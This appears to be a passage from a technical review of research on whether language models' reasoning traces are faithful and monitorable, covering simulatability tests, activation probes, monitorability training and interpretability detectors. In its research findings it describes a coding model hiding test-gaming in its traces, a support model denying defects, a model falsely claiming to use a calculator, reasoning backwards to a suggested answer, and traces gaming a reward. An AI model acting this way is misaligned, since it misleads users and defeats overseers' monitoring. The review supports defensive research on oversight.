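The researchers tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on yes-or-no questions that require several facts, and on choosing the better of two replies to a post. Language models wrote six or ten related questions for each explanation, and three people judged what answer, if any, the explanation implied for each one. Precision, the share of implied answers that matched the model's actual answers, was about 80%, where guessing would give 50%. Reasoning written before the answer did not have substantially higher precision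 than explanations written after it. In one example, GPT-4 said that it was hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca because people there don't commonly eat pork, then said that pork belly was not hard to find.

Precision did not correlate with how plausible people found the explanations, but it was lower for bad ones. It fell from 83% to 38% when Chen and colleagues made a model justify the answer it had rejected. However, the people judging the explanations often disagreed, with a kappa of 0.50 on the yes-or-no questions and 0.27 on the replies. The study also had no round without explanations, so readers might have predicted some of the 80% without them.

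### Whether explanations mention the inputs that mattered

An explanation can also help a reader by identifying which parts of a question the answer depends on. An early test of this inserted a word into the question and, if the answer changed, checked whether the explanation mentioned the word. Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Probabilities Also Matter* that a model could pass every time by repeating the whole question in its explanation. A keyword search for acknowledged cues has the same weakness. The word-insertion test also ignores large shifts in an answer's probability that don't change the top answer, such as a rise from 1% to 49%.

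Their *correlational counterfactual test* instead asks whether explanations mention influential words more often than unimportant ones. It measures a word's impact by the total variation distance between the model's answer probabilities before and after the insertion:

impact = ½ Σ |p_before(answer) − p_after(answer)|

The score is the correlation, over many insertions, between a word's impact and whether the explanation mentions it. In one example, the model has to decide how "The horses are scrawny" relates to a sentence about four horses pulling a carriage. Inserting "joyous" before "horses" in the carriage sentence had an impact of 0.7, and the explanation said that the horses were joyous and therefore not scrawny. A faithful model should mention high-impact words in this way.

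The table gives the results for Llama 2 70B when it explained its answer afterwards.

| Task | Changed answers whose explanation omitted the word | Correlation between impact and mention |
|---|---|---|
| Whether one sentence implies another | 29.3% | 0.411 |
| Multiple-choice common sense | 24.1% | 0.083 |
| Finding the sentence that defies common sense | 70.0% | 0.172 |

The multiple-choice explanations look the most faithful on the older test and the least faithful on the correlation. They tended to repeat large parts of the question, so they mentioned the inserted word whether or not it mattered. Having the model reason before it answered lowered the correlation on the first two tasks and raised it on the third.

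*Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (2025) found that a simpler version of the score, which records only whether the answer changed, predicts most of the variation in the original. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) extends the method to models that process images.

All of these versions give credit for mentioning a word, even in an illogical argument, and a random adjective rarely matters to a real decision. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) tests concepts instead. Using three models and two sets of questions, it checks whether a model's explanations mention the concepts that most affect its answers. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, report that this study found explanations less faithful on ethical issues and in larger models. They object that changing one concept at a time misses how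 factors interact. When they applied the method to breast cancer records, it also produced patient records that were medically inconsistent.

### Predicting newer models on real cases

Mayne and colleagues took their related questions from existing datasets instead of editing questions. A model might read a description of a patient, predict whether he has heart disease, and explain its prediction. Five other language models then predict the first model's answer for a second patient from the dataset who differs in at most two features. The study covered 18 models and 7,000 pairs of cases about health, income, employment, marketing and moral dilemmas.

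Their score divides the gain by the largest gain possible:

normalised gain = (accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

For the loan observer, this is 0.12 / 0.40, or 30%. The explanations reduced her errors by 30%, counting any new ones they caused.

Explanations raised accuracy for all 18 models, by 3.8 to 10.8 points, with normalised gains of 11.0% to 36.5%. The researchers reached the same conclusions using reasoning traces instead of explanations written for users. The normalised gain varied more by subject than by model, from 6.0% on moral dilemmas to 42.8% on diabetes. Larger models did better within the open Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 families, but there was no clear trend among proprietary models.

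Some of the remaining errors occur because the models give different answers to the same question, which no explanation can predict. An observer who knew each model's most likely answer to every question would have reached a normalised gain of 77.8% for Qwen3-32B and 91.0% for Gemma 3 27B. The actual gain was about 35% for both, so most of the shortfall has some other cause.

Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five observers predict wrongly after reading it. This happened in 6% to 15% of cases for the ten models they list. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, citing a principle against taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve, so the four men died in both versions. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly here. But in the income questions, misleading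 explanations were more common when education or occupation changed, and no more common when sex, race or age did. This suggests that models often struggle to describe how they use the most relevant factors, and that hiding social bias is not the main problem.

Mayne and colleagues also argue that their test will outlast cue tests, which stop working once the cues no longer change models' answers. That seems right in principle, although the cues in Young's 2026 test still changed about a third of the answers.

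#### Explanations borrowed from another model

Any sensible explanation might help an observer predict the model's behaviour, whether or not it describes that model. To check, the researchers replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer.

| Model family | Normalised gain, own explanation | Normalised gain, borrowed explanation |
|---|---|---|
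| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

A model's own explanations were better in every family, by 1.7 to 4.3 points. Mayne and colleagues conclude that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves, and the consistency of the advantage supports this. But borrowed explanations gave about nine-tenths of the benefit. They may work because models trained on similar text weigh similar factors, in which case a borrowed explanation can accurately describe both models. Or they may prompt the observer to think harder about the case. The difference between the two columns is therefore a better measure of self-knowledge than the total gain.

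The observers in this study were all language models. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) also tested human users, and Mayne and colleagues describe its results as positive.

### Training models to write informative traces

Developers can also train a model to write traces that make its behaviour easier to predict. Their aim is *monitorability*, which is how well an observer can detect a given property of the model's behaviour, such as cheating on a task. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) concludes that detecting such properties by reading the trace will become harder as models grow more capable.

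One approach, in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026), tells the model that a simulator will read its trace and predict its answer to an altered question. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, do without an observer and reward traces for carrying information about the model's own output. For a question x, the model writes n traces c₁ to cₙ, each followed by an output y. The reward for trace i is

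reward(i) = [log p(yᵢ | x, cᵢ) − log((1/n) Σₖ p(yᵢ | x, cₖ))] / length of yᵢ

The first term is high if the trace makes its own output likely, and the second is high if the traces in the group make that output likely on average. Suppose an output has a probability of 0.9 after its own trace and 0.1 after each of the three other traces in the group. The average is 0.3, so the reward before dividing by length is log(0.9 / 0.3), or about 1.1. If all four traces gave the output a probability of 0.9, the reward would be zero. The reward is therefore zero on any question that the model always answers the same way, however accurate the trace is.

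Averaged over many samples, the reward estimates the *mutual information* between trace and output, which is how much the trace reduces uncertainty about the output for someone who already knows the question. The researchers cap the reward so that training focuses on the least informative traces. They also penalise the model for changing which outputs follow a given trace, to discourage it from inventing a private code.

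They tried this on three models whose earlier training had made their traces less informative. One was a coding model that passed the visible tests, failed hidden ones, and concealed this in its traces. Another was a customer-support model that denied product defects. In both cases, a monitor model tried to detect the bad behaviour by reading the traces.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Coding solutions that cheated | 86.3% | 26.6% |
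| Cheating that the monitor caught | 1.4% | 37.4% |
| Defects that the support model denied | 55.6% | 24.5% |
| Denials that the monitor caught | 39.5% | 93.1% |

The third model had learned to write shorter traces, which lowered a judge's score for completeness and readability from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4 on difficult science questions. The new training recovered 56% of that loss while keeping 80% of the reduction in length. On two other question sets it recovered 42% and 24%, less than the "most or all" that Anwar and colleagues claim in their summary.

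A trace can become more informative in two ways. In *revelation*, the model behaves as before, but its trace reveals more of what it is doing. In *replacement*, both its reasoning and its behaviour change. Most of the coding model's improvement in correct solutions was replacement, since the model would have produced correct code from the new traces even before the new training. This is better for users, but it doesn't mean that the traces became more likely to reveal cheating. The monitor caught more of the remaining cheating, which fits revelation, but that cheating may also have been the kind that was easier to catch.

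The training also helped a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model whose traces had not been degraded. Monitors read part of a trace and predicted whether the response would be unsafe. Their balanced accuracy, the average of their accuracy on safe and unsafe responses, improved by 3 to 11 points.

There is less evidence that the traces had more influence on the answer after training. The researchers used Du and colleagues' method on moral dilemmas with a cue and found a consequential passage in 24% of GPT-OSS-20B's traces before training and 32% after. The 95% intervals overlap, and the traces had more than doubled in length, which gave them more chances to contain such a passage.

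A model could also earn the reward by copying its answer into the trace. In an earlier study, *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) prove that a trace must carry information about the output to help a monitor, but that this isn't enough. A justification written to fit an answer the model had already chosen can also carry such information. During training, they told GPT-OSS-120B that an evaluator would reward reasoning that made its answer predictable, and the share of traces with at least two copies of the answer rose from 3.8% to 55.1%.

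The researchers found few deliberate attempts to game the reward. The information estimate rose from 0.051 to 0.064, which they did not consider a meaningful difference. But the rise is about as large as the gain the training itself had produced over ordinary training (0.039 to 0.051), so it is too large to dismiss. Some of it may be an effect of the prompt, since they didn't run ordinary training with the same wording.

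### What a successful prediction proves

A false explanation can predict behaviour well. Suppose the loan model refuses people because of their postcode but writes that their income is too low. If most applicants from the refused postcodes have low incomes, an observer who believes the explanation will usually predict correctly. Only high-income applicants from those postcodes, or low-income applicants from elsewhere, would expose it, so the test depends heavily on which related questions the evaluator chooses. *FRAME* (2022) makes a similar point, that an explanation can be a useful guide to a model's behaviour without explaining its whole reasoning process.

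Questions that differ too much from the original are also a problem, because predicting the model's answer can require information that its explanation doesn't give. Mayne and colleagues take an example from the 2023 study in which a model answers that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea because it weighs 2 grams and the pea 1 gram. To predict whether the model will answer that a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill, the observer must know what weight the model would give for a dollar bill. An observer who doesn't know this might predict wrongly even if the explanation has no fault.

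A failed prediction doesn't prove that an explanation was false either. GPT-4 may have used the claim about pork when it answered the sandwich question, but not when it answered the one about pork belly. An accurate explanation can also be too brief to help. "Refused because income is too low" may be true of the loan model, but it doesn't state the threshold, so an observer would still have to guess about borderline applicants. At the other extreme, Chen and colleagues note that a model's weights are a perfectly faithful account of its behaviour, but no person could use them to predict it.

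## Reading the model's answer from its activations while it reasons

A probe can often predict a model's final answer from its activations while the model is still writing the trace. If the probe can do this while the text still presents the question as open, the trace is misleading about how much the model has left to work out. Researchers use the term *performative reasoning* for step-by-step text that a model writes after it has internally settled on its answer, without saying so.

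### Training a probe on partial traces

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, trained probes of this kind on two large open-weight reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS 120B. They recorded each model's activations at every token and layer as it answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Redux, a corrected set of exam questions in 57 subjects. They then cut the traces at random points and trained the probe to predict the letter the model eventually chose, right or wrong, from the activations before the cut. They could then run the probe at every point of a new trace and track how the probability of each option changed.

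A linear probe that saw one token's activations at a time predicted R1's answer 31.85% of the time, where chance is about 28%. An *attention probe* managed 87.98%. It uses the activations h₁ to hₜ of all the tokens so far and, in simplified form, takes a weighted average of them before classifying the result:

average = Σ wᵢhᵢ, with wᵢ proportional to exp(q · hᵢ)

The probe learns the vector q, which determines which tokens get a large weight. This probably helps because not every token's activations contain the model's answer. In the puzzle about Mia's pens, the activations at the last word of "48 minus 9 is" may contain 39, while those at "boxes" may not. A single-token probe fails if the trace stops at "boxes", but an attention probe can still use an earlier token.

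A probe this flexible might be working out the answer itself. Boppana and colleagues tried to rule this out by training an identical probe on random labels, which scored 28.24%. This control is weak because a probe trained on random labels should fail on new questions however much it can compute. Questions that the model gets wrong are more informative. In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) tested a similar probe on 102 questions that Qwen3-8B got wrong. The probe's output matched the model's answer about 80% of the time and the right answer about 12% of the time, so it was probably reading the model's answer rather than solving the question.

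### What a reader of the text misses

Boppana and colleagues compared the probe with two other ways of predicting the final answer from part of a trace. One was early answering, which forces the model to choose a letter partway through. The other was a text reader, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was given the partial trace and either predicted the model's answer or replied "N/A".

On MMLU-Redux, the probe and the forced answers were highly accurate from the start of the trace, and the text reader caught up only later. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, all three methods started near chance and improved at similar speeds. The researchers summarise this in a *performativity rate*:

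rate = average of |slope of probe accuracy − slope of text reader's accuracy|

Suppose the probe's accuracy rises steadily from 80% to 95% over a trace, while the text reader's rises from 20% to 95%. Over the whole trace, the slopes are 0.15 and 0.75, and the rate is the difference between them, 0.60.

| Model and questions | Probe against text reader | Forced answer against text reader |
|---|---|---|
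| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU-Redux | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS 120B, MMLU-Redux | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS 120B, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

R1's reasoning was far more performative on the easier questions, many of which mainly require recall. The difference was much smaller for GPT-OSS, whose rate of performative reasoning on the hard questions was still about half its rate on the easy ones. The probe was also less reliable on the hard questions. Boppana and colleagues trained it on MMLU-Redux and applied it to GPQA-Diamond without retraining it, and there it predicted GPT-OSS's answer only 51% of the time.

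The rate can be near zero even when the trace leaves out information. For example, it would be zero if the probe were always 30 points ahead of the text reader and both improved at the same speed. On GPQA-Diamond, the probe and the forced answers did stay somewhat ahead of the text reader.

The text reader also had instructions not to solve the question and to prefer "N/A" to an early guess. A strong model could often predict R1's answer to an easy question without reading any of the trace, by answering the question itself. The gap therefore measures how late the trace reveals the answer. That is the right measure for performative reasoning, but it doesn't show that the answer was hard to guess without access to R1's activations.

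One of the clearest cases is a question about what the term "New World Order" means. Before the trace began, the probe gave R1's eventual answer a probability of over 90%. R1 then wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, while that probability stayed the same.

### Backtracking and model size

Reasoning models often write "wait" or "let me reconsider", which would be especially misleading if the model had already settled on its answer. Boppana and colleagues sorted R1's MMLU-Redux traces by whether the probe's confidence stayed at 90% or above throughout. In the 215 traces where it did, 2.0% of steps contained backtracking, a sudden realisation or a reconsideration, compared with 4.5% in the other 307. For GPT-OSS, the figures were 5.3% and 9.6%.

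Expressions of doubt are therefore some evidence that the model was unsure. A twofold difference is much weaker than Boppana and colleagues' claim in their abstract that such moments occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts in the probe's prediction. Harder questions may also produce both more doubt in the text and lower probe confidence, without either one tracking the other.

The link between expressions of doubt and changes in the probe's answer mostly disappears at the level of single steps. The researchers looked for jumps of 20 points in the probability of the probe's top answer and checked whether an expression of doubt came within ten steps. For R1 on MMLU-Redux, reconsiderations were twice as common after a jump as at other times, but this didn't hold on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS, the expressions of doubt tended to come before the jumps. Changing the size of the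 window or the jump altered the results substantially. A reader who sees "wait, that's wrong" therefore can't conclude that the model's answer changed at that point.

Larger models seem to settle on an answer earlier. The researchers trained probes on four smaller models that had learned from R1's outputs. Averaged over the whole trace, the best probe's accuracy on MMLU-Redux was 55% for the model with 1.5 billion parameters, 73% for the one with 32 billion and 88% for R1 itself. The probe's lead over the text reader was also smaller in the smaller models, particularly in the first half of the trace. This is probably because a small model has to work out what a large one can recall. But many of the probes on the 14- and 32-billion-parameter models failed to train properly, so the exact differences between sizes are uncertain.

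### Whether the later steps still matter

The answer a probe detects early can differ from the model's final answer. In another of Boppana and colleagues' examples, R1 had to predict what a line of code prints in Python 3. The probe reached 90% confidence in the correct answer for Python 2. At step 38 the model identified the difference between the versions, and both the text and the probe switched to another option. Stopping the trace at 90% confidence would have produced the wrong answer.

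Such cases are uncommon. When the researchers stopped R1's traces as soon as the probe's confidence reached 95% and took the probe's answer, they kept 97% of the original accuracy on MMLU-Redux and used 68% fewer tokens. On GPQA-Diamond, an 80% threshold also kept 97% of the accuracy, with half as many tokens.

In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) looked for the point at which a model settles on an answer. They forced an answer after every sentence of the trace and defined the *commitment boundary* as the sentence that raised the model's confidence most. It came after 13% to 23% of the trace in Gemma 4 26B, depending on the questions, and after 43% to 68% in GPT-OSS-20B. They conclude that the model family matters more than the difficulty of the task. This is compatible with Boppana and colleagues' findings, despite the apparent conflict, because Scalena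 and colleagues dropped every question that the model could answer correctly without a trace. That removed most of the easy recall questions, on which R1's reasoning was most performative.

Scalena and colleagues also changed some of the numbers in GPT-OSS-20B's traces on competition mathematics. When they changed 20% of the numbers after the boundary, the answer stayed the same in 95% of cases, and when they changed half of them, it stayed the same in 72%. When they instead changed numbers before the boundary and removed the later text, the answer stayed the same in only 61% and 27% of cases, respectively. The later steps mattered less, but changing them could still change the answer, so it was not irrevocably fixed at the boundary.

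It is also hard to show that a check was pointless. A real check that finds no error will leave the probability of the answer flat, even if it would have caught an error had there been one. A better test would be to plant an error before the boundary and measure how often the later steps correct it. Scalena and colleagues warn against treating the later text as useless, since it may affect things other than the answer they forced.

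### An answer that is only the next word

A more basic problem is that a successful probe may be detecting the next word rather than a decision. A trace that weighs several options has to name them, and just before the model writes a name, its activations must contain whatever it needs to write that name.

Han and colleagues tested this with puzzles that have several candidate answers. They took the token just before Qwen3.5-4B first named a wrong candidate, using only traces in which it had not yet named the right one. They trained two probes at these positions, one to predict the candidate about to appear and the other to predict the final answer. The first was right 96.6% of the time and the second 22.1%, compared with 18.6% for guessing. The final answer became easy to read only when the model was about to write it. A probe's accuracy rose from 18% sixteen tokens before the answer first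 appeared in the conclusion to 86% one token before.

The results were different in a setting closer to Boppana and colleagues'. With an attention probe on Qwen3-8B's traces for MMLU questions, the final answer was much easier to read than the option the trace would mention next. The probe for the final answer beat its baseline by 63 percentage points, and by 40 points before the trace had mentioned any option. Words the model was about to write are therefore unlikely to explain most of the early readings from R1. Han and colleagues can't say why the order reversed, because the model, task, probe and positions all changed between the two experiments.

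In an exploratory test, they also swapped activations within a trace, replacing those from just before Qwen3.5-4B named one candidate with those from just before it named another. The model then wrote the other candidate's name 70% of the time, but its final answer changed in only 0.5% of cases, compared with 0.3% without a swap. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) describes a similarly local effect, in which removing the direction for an answer word made a DeepSeek model write "impu" for "impus" but left the sentence around it intact.

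Steering gives more direct evidence that a model uses the information a probe detects. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, found that a linear probe could predict whether a reasoning model would call a software tool, in some cases before the model had written any reasoning. When they pushed the activations along the direction that encoded this choice, the behaviour flipped in 7% to 79% of examples, depending on the model and the test. The model then often justified the new choice in its reasoning trace instead of resisting it. The early signal clearly matters to the decision where flip rates were highest, but where they were lowest the probe may mostly be detecting something correlated with the decision.

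### Probing for the influence of a hint

Researchers can also use probes to look for the influence of the hints used in cue tests. In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) ran three small models on multiple-choice questions with and without a hint. They call an answer *motivated* if the model switched to the hinted option, *aligned* if it would have chosen that option anyway, and *resistant* if it kept a different answer. Traces that don't mention the hint can look the same in motivated and aligned cases, so the researchers trained probes only on those traces.

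They measured success by the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen motivated case scores higher than a randomly chosen case of another kind (0.5 is chance). Before the model had written anything, the probes picked out motivated cases with an AUC between 0.65 and 0.82. These early probes distinguished motivated from aligned cases about as well as GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model that read the entire trace. Probes applied at the end of the trace did better than GPT-5 nano, by a wide margin for Qwen and Gemma and a narrower one for Llama.

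The comparison favours the probes, which were trained on thousands of labelled examples, while GPT-5 nano had only a description of the task. A stronger reader might close some of the gap. It is unclear what the probes detected. In aligned cases the model preferred the hinted option all along, often because that option was right, so a probe could succeed by detecting that the hinted option looks wrong to the model. This would still be a useful warning, but it isn't the same as detecting an argument the model built to fit the hint. Mirtaheri and Belkin leave open whether the features their probes use have any causal role.

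In their other experiment, they trained a probe to identify which option the hint had pointed to. In one layer of Qwen3-8B, the probe's accuracy was 99% at the start of the trace, fell towards chance in the middle and rose to 95% near the end. The researchers suggest that the model returns to the hint as it approaches its answer. But probes could also recover the hinted option at the end of traces whose answers had not followed the hint, so recovering that option doesn't show that the answer depended on the hint.

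### Turning activations into words

All of these probes need labels, which Mirtaheri and Belkin could create only because they knew which sentence to remove from the prompt. Other methods turn activations into words, so a researcher doesn't have to decide in advance what to look for.

In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues introduced one such method, the *Jacobian lens*, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. A Jacobian is a table of derivatives that records how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, write the lens for layer ℓ as

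J_ℓ = average over t of Σ ∂h_(L,t′) / ∂h_(ℓ,t), summed over t′ ≥ t

Here h_(ℓ,t) is the activations at layer ℓ and token t, and L is the last layer. The matrix J_ℓ estimates how a small change in layer ℓ at one token affects the last layer at that token and all later ones. Researchers calculate it once per layer from ordinary text. Wang and colleagues used 1,000 short Wikipedia passages.

To read an activation, researchers multiply it by J_ℓ and then apply the model's usual last step, which turns activations into a probability for every token. Each token has its own direction in the layer, and these directions make up the *J-space*. In the pen puzzle, activations that point strongly along the direction for "48" would suggest that the model is disposed to write "48" at some point, even if the next word is "boxes". Older lenses, by contrast, mainly estimate the next token. Barez and colleagues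 note that researchers can also use the J-space directions to intervene on the model, which older lenses mostly don't allow. They can then test whether a word found by the lens affects the model's behaviour.

*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) reports that the lens returned "secretly" and "trick" for a model disposed to write malicious code, and "reward" and "bias" for one trained to exploit the biases of its reward model. But the lens uses a single average Jacobian, while the true Jacobian depends on the prompt and the position, so the average can be wrong for any particular trace. The lens also works mainly with single tokens, which suits an answer such as "48" better than an idea that takes a sentence to express.

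The results also depend on which words a researcher looks for. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) tested whether the lens could detect that a model had recognised a test without saying so. A readout from Anthropic gave a median AUC of 0.53 across four benchmarks, barely above chance. An extended list of words raised the median to 0.72, although one benchmark stayed near chance.

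Another approach is to train a language model, called an *activation oracle*, to answer questions about a different model's activations. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) describes training the oracle on examples that pair an activation with a written answer about it. A user can then ask in plain English what the other model is planning to answer. The oracle's reply is also generated text, and may be wrong or incomplete. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes oracles that fail to report particular concepts even when the activations contain them.

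### A detector built on the J-space

Wang and colleagues used the Jacobian lens to build VERITAS, a detector for unfaithful traces. They took questions that each had one trace labelled faithful and one labelled unfaithful. They divided each trace into five equal parts, averaged the activations in each part at each layer, and subtracted the unfaithful average from the faithful one. The tokens whose J-space directions were closest to this difference included "text", "provided", "statement" and "assess".

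For a new trace, VERITAS measures how closely the activations align with these tokens' directions. It records where the alignment is strong in the network and the trace, which tokens are involved and how the alignment changes. A simple classifier turns these measurements into a verdict. The table gives the classifier's balanced accuracy (chance is 0.5), averaged over five datasets, using activations from each of two models.

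| Method | Qwen3-4B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| VERITAS | 0.749 | 0.737 |
| Ordinary probe on the last token | 0.637 | 0.644 |
| Judge model reading the text | 0.575 | 0.502 |

VERITAS did best on traces written under a misleading hint (0.852 and 0.884) and worst on biomedical questions (0.641 and 0.621). It kept 88% to 90% of its accuracy when Wang and colleagues trained it on one dataset and applied it unchanged to another. The judges were small models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, so their low scores are weak evidence of how well a strong judge could do.

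The bigger problem is that Wang and colleagues recorded the activations while Qwen or Llama read existing traces, many of them written by other models such as GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The detector therefore mostly measures how one model responds to another model's text. The labels also came from the text. In the dataset with hints, a trace counted as faithful if it acknowledged relying on the hint. In the other four datasets, experts labelled the written reasoning.

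VERITAS would have to give the same score to the two identical pen traces, even though only one is faithful. Telling them apart would require activations recorded from the original model while it wrote each trace. VERITAS may still be a good text classifier, and it shows that a model's activations can help classify a trace.

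## Comparing the reasoning with internal features and circuits

A probe can detect which answer a model is likely to give, but not how the model computes it. To check a written step such as "Four boxes of 12 make 48 pens", a researcher must find out whether the network multiplied 12 by 4 and then used the result. Features and circuits come closer to showing this. A sparse autoencoder splits activations into features that a researcher can compare and remove, and circuit tracing estimates how features affect one another.

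### Three traced calculations

In 2025, interpretability researchers used *attribution graphs* to trace three short calculations by Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model. To make each graph, they replaced parts of the network with a substitute built from sparse features and ran a prompt through the modified network. They then estimated how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the next token.

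In the first calculation, the model needed the square root of 0.64. The graph showed that the model found it by taking the square root of 64, so the written step matched the computation.

The second calculation required the cosine of 23,423, which the model can't work out directly. It wrote that it had used a calculator, but it didn't have one, and the graph contained no sign of a real calculation, so the number was probably a guess. The graph leaves out some of what the network does, though, so the model could have used something not shown in it, such as the fact that the cosine of a random number is most likely to be close to 1 or −1.

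In the third, the model had to find the same cosine and multiply it by 5, but the prompt said that the user had got 4 by hand. The graph showed features for 4 and 5 combining to produce 0.8, which the model then wrote down as the cosine. It had divided the suggested answer by 5 to get a cosine that would produce that answer. The written steps reverse this order, starting with a cosine of 0.8 and multiplying it by 5 to get 4. The multiplication is correct, so a coherence scorer could mark the reasoning down only because nothing supports the 0.8.

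The researchers checked this account in two ways. When they suppressed the features for 4, for 5 or for dividing by 5, the model moved away from 0.8. When they changed the answer that the user suggested, the trace in the cosine problem changed to reach the new answer, but in the square-root problem the model kept finding 8, with some second-guessing.

This is strong evidence about these three prompts, but we can't infer much from it about how often models reason backwards. The researchers also had a good idea of what they would find, so it's unclear whether the method would catch a case that nobody suspected. The graphs didn't show why the model used the hint, because the method doesn't trace what determines which earlier tokens a model draws on.

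### Comparing the features behind two answers

Tracing three prompts by hand is slow. In *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) propose an automatic score based on a simpler comparison. They test whether a model uses the same features to reach its answer when it reasons first as when it answers directly, and whether those features affect the answer. They tested five open models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters on grade-school maths, logic and two sets of school science questions.

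The researchers run each question through the model twice. In the first run, the model answers directly, and they record the activations in one layer just before the answer. In the second, the model writes a reasoning trace first, and they record the same layer after the trace, again just before the answer. They pass both recordings through the same sparse autoencoder, because feature 500 in one autoencoder would have no particular relation to feature 500 in another.

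Three measures describe how similar the two sets of features are. If **a** lists the feature activations for the direct answer and **b** lists those for the answer after reasoning, then

cosine = (**a** · **b**) / (length of **a** × length of **b**)

Jaccard = features active in both / features active in either

recall = Σ bᵢ / Σ aᵢ, over the features active in the direct answer

Suppose the direct answer activates feature A at 3 and feature B at 4, while the answer after reasoning activates A at 3 and C at 4. The cosine similarity is 9/25, or 0.36. One of the three features is active in both, so the Jaccard score is 0.33. The recall is 3/7, or 0.43.

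The real scores were much higher. For Llama 3.1 8B on the logic questions, the cosine was 0.91, the Jaccard score 0.61 and the recall 0.86.

### Removing the shared features

Overlap doesn't show that the model uses the shared features, so Wang and colleagues remove them. The autoencoder estimates how much these features contribute to the direct answer's activations, r. The researchers subtract that contribution to get r′, let the model finish its run, and measure how far the probability of its answer falls:

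Δp = p(answer | r) − p(answer | r′)

If the probability falls from 0.9 to 0.3, Δp is 0.6. A value near zero means that the model would have been about as likely to give its answer without the shared features.

As controls, the researchers removed randomly chosen features that were active only in the direct answer. In one control, they removed as many as there were shared features. In another, they removed enough to change the activations by about as much in total as removing the shared features did. They also removed the same number of the direct answer's strongest features. The table gives Δp for four of the 20 combinations of model and question set, averaged over layers.

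| Model and questions | Shared features | Random, same number | Random, same size of change | Strongest features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, school science (ARC-Easy) | 0.81 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.82 |
| Qwen3-8B, logic | 0.64 | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.68 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, school science (ARC-Easy) | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.37 |
| Qwen3-8B, grade-school maths | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.19 |

Wang and colleagues say the random removals had almost no effect. That is fair for Gemma, but for Llama on school science, a random removal did about half as much damage as removing the shared features.

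A further control gives a rough estimate of the noise. Features that are active only after reasoning contribute nothing to the direct answer's activations, so removing them from the direct-answer run should change nothing. The measured drop was small, between 0.008 and 0.096, but for Qwen3-8B on grade-school maths it was 0.081, nearly half the effect of removing the shared features.

The last column of the table also raises a problem for the method. The shared features had about the same effect as the strongest ones, and Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that reuse matters as much as strength. But a strong feature is more likely to be active in both runs, so the two sets may contain mostly the same features. Counting the features that appear in both sets would help settle this.

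The researchers also ran the reverse experiment, in which they set the activations to zero, put back only the shared features, and measured how much of the lost probability returned. The shared features restored 105% of it on average, compared with 45% for random features from the direct answer. The difference was large for the Qwen models, where random features restored between 7% and 14%. For Llama, random features restored between 92% and 94%, so almost any selection of features would have restored most of the probability.

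The shared features might also represent the format of the questions rather than their content. When Wang and colleagues left out features that were shared on more than 90% of the questions in a set, most of the effect usually remained. They report that 87% remained on average, although the 15 figures in their table average 82%. On the logic questions, only 49% remained for Gemma 2 9B and 30% for Llama, so much of what looked like shared reasoning in those two models came from features that appeared on nearly every question.

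### Why similar features are weak evidence

Wang and colleagues then checked whether traces with more overlap also had a higher Δp. They split each set of results at the median Δp and the median cosine. By construction, about half of all traces had an above-median Δp, compared with 54% of traces with an above-median cosine. High overlap therefore raised the chance of a high causal effect by only about four percentage points, or 8% in relative terms. The average correlations between Δp and the three overlap measures ranged from about zero to 0.2.

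One reason may be redundancy. If a model has two routes to the same answer, removing the shared features can do little damage even when they are strongly active. Whatever the reason, finding that a trace and a direct answer "activate the same concepts" is very weak evidence that the model relied on those concepts.

Parcalabescu and Frank made a similar distinction in 2024 between *self-consistency* and faithfulness. Their test, CC-SHAP, compares how much each token in the question contributes to the model's answer with how much it contributes to the written reasoning. If the answer depends mainly on "12" and "4" while the reasoning depends mainly on "Mia", the score is low. SHAP, the method used to calculate these contributions, compares the model's output with and without a token for different selections of the other tokens. With n tokens there are 2ⁿ selections, so an exact calculation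 for a 20-token question would need over a million.

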